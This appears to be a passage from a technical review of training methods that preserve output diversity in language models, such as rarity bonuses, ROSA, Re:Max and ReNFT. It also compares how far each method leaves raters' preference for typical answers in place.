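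A rarity bonus can lower pass@1 while raising pass@k. In Hwang and Hwang's majority-vote experiment, the bonus that prevented collapse raised pass@32 but removed nearly all the gain in pass@1. Someone who can check many answers would accept that trade-off, but a user who reads only one would be worse off.

Diverse preference optimisation, one of the training methods that Zhang and colleagues list, builds preference pairs with rare, high-quality answers as winners and common, low-quality answers as losers. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn a negative typicality weight, so the method could counter raters' preference for typical answers in the preference data itself. Without a reliable measure of quality, however, it will train the model to favour unusual answers regardless of quality.

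GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that diversity bonuses can rank worse models above better ones. If each answer's reward is multiplied by the share of other answers that differ from it, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores zero, while one that gives this answer half the time and a useless one the other half scores 0.25. The model with the highest possible score may still be a good one, but training can favour worse models before reaching it.

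Their alternative, ROSA, treats variety as a response to uncertainty about what people want. It uses many reward functions instead of one, draws several answers, and counts only the best answer under each reward function. Suppose 70% of users want a pun and 30% want a one-liner, and nobody values the other kind. If the model draws two answers and each is a pun with probability p, its average score is

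0.7 [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.3 [1 − p²],

which is highest at p = 0.7. Maximising the ordinary average reward would make every joke a pun. With five answers instead of two, the best p falls to 55%. The optimum never includes an answer that nobody wants, but the developer needs a distribution of reward functions, which pooled preference data don't directly provide.

### Practising answers the model has already found

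d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds during training, to protect solutions it might stop sampling. The model keeps training on all the stored solutions to a problem equally, however often it found each one. They call the method Re:Max when they combine it with MaxRL, a recent reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Re:Max was tested on ModeBench, a set of graph-colouring, arithmetic, programming, algebra and meal-planning problems that each have many solutions. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions. On average across the five kinds of problem, it also beat several methods that reward diversity, including some that did very well on one kind.

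Practising the solutions equally helped. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead had the model practise solutions in proportion to how often it had found them, it gave about 0.6 fewer colourings per graph problem, and its pass@8 on those problems was 6.6 points lower. The method requires extra training on up to 16 stored examples each time a problem comes up, and it can preserve only solutions that the model has found at least once. The training experiments used models of at most three billion parameters.

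An experiment with image generators suggests that collapse is often reversible, because the generator can still make the lost images, although they have become improbable. In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) started from a generator that had lost most of its variety through training on a reward. They generated pairs of images from the same prompt and random noise. For one image, they used the frozen base model for a third of the generation steps. For the other, they ran a third of the steps without the prompt, which exposed the generator's new tendencies. They then trained the generator towards one image in each pair, usually using the original reward to choose which. After 50 training steps, the generator kept about 99% of its reward, while diversity rose by 59% on one test and 55% on another.

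### Which methods counter a preference in the data?

Most of these methods correct the training objective. They differ in how much of a typicality preference remains if raters have put one into the reward. The table gives the ratio of two jokes' probabilities at each method's theoretical optimum. The jokes have equal true utility, the reference model produces one four times as often as the other, and α and β are both 0.1.

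| Method | Common joke : rare joke |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | 16 : 1 |
| Separate weights (typicality 0.1, entropy 0.2) | 4 : 1 |
| Rarity bonus of −0.1 log π_ref | 4 : 1 |
| Rarity bonus of −0.2 log π_ref | 1 : 1 |
| IPS-GRPO without a KL penalty, if the common joke's reward is 1 | 1.16 : 1 |
| Preference matching without a threshold | 1.15 : 1 |
| MARA, if both jokes count as good | 1 : 1 |

Preference matching and IPS-GRPO leave the preference in place but stop training from magnifying it. MARA overrides the preference among good answers, although the biased reward still determines which answers are good enough. A rarity bonus can cancel the preference exactly, but only if the developer knows how strong the preference is and whether raters respond to an answer's total log-probability or its average per token.

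The strongest results, for IPS-GRPO and Re:Max, come from tasks where a program scores the answers, so the rewards don't reflect raters' preference for familiar text. On these tasks, changing the objective or the training examples can restore variety. The experiments didn't test how well the same methods would work on stories and jokes scored by a reward model that favors typical text.
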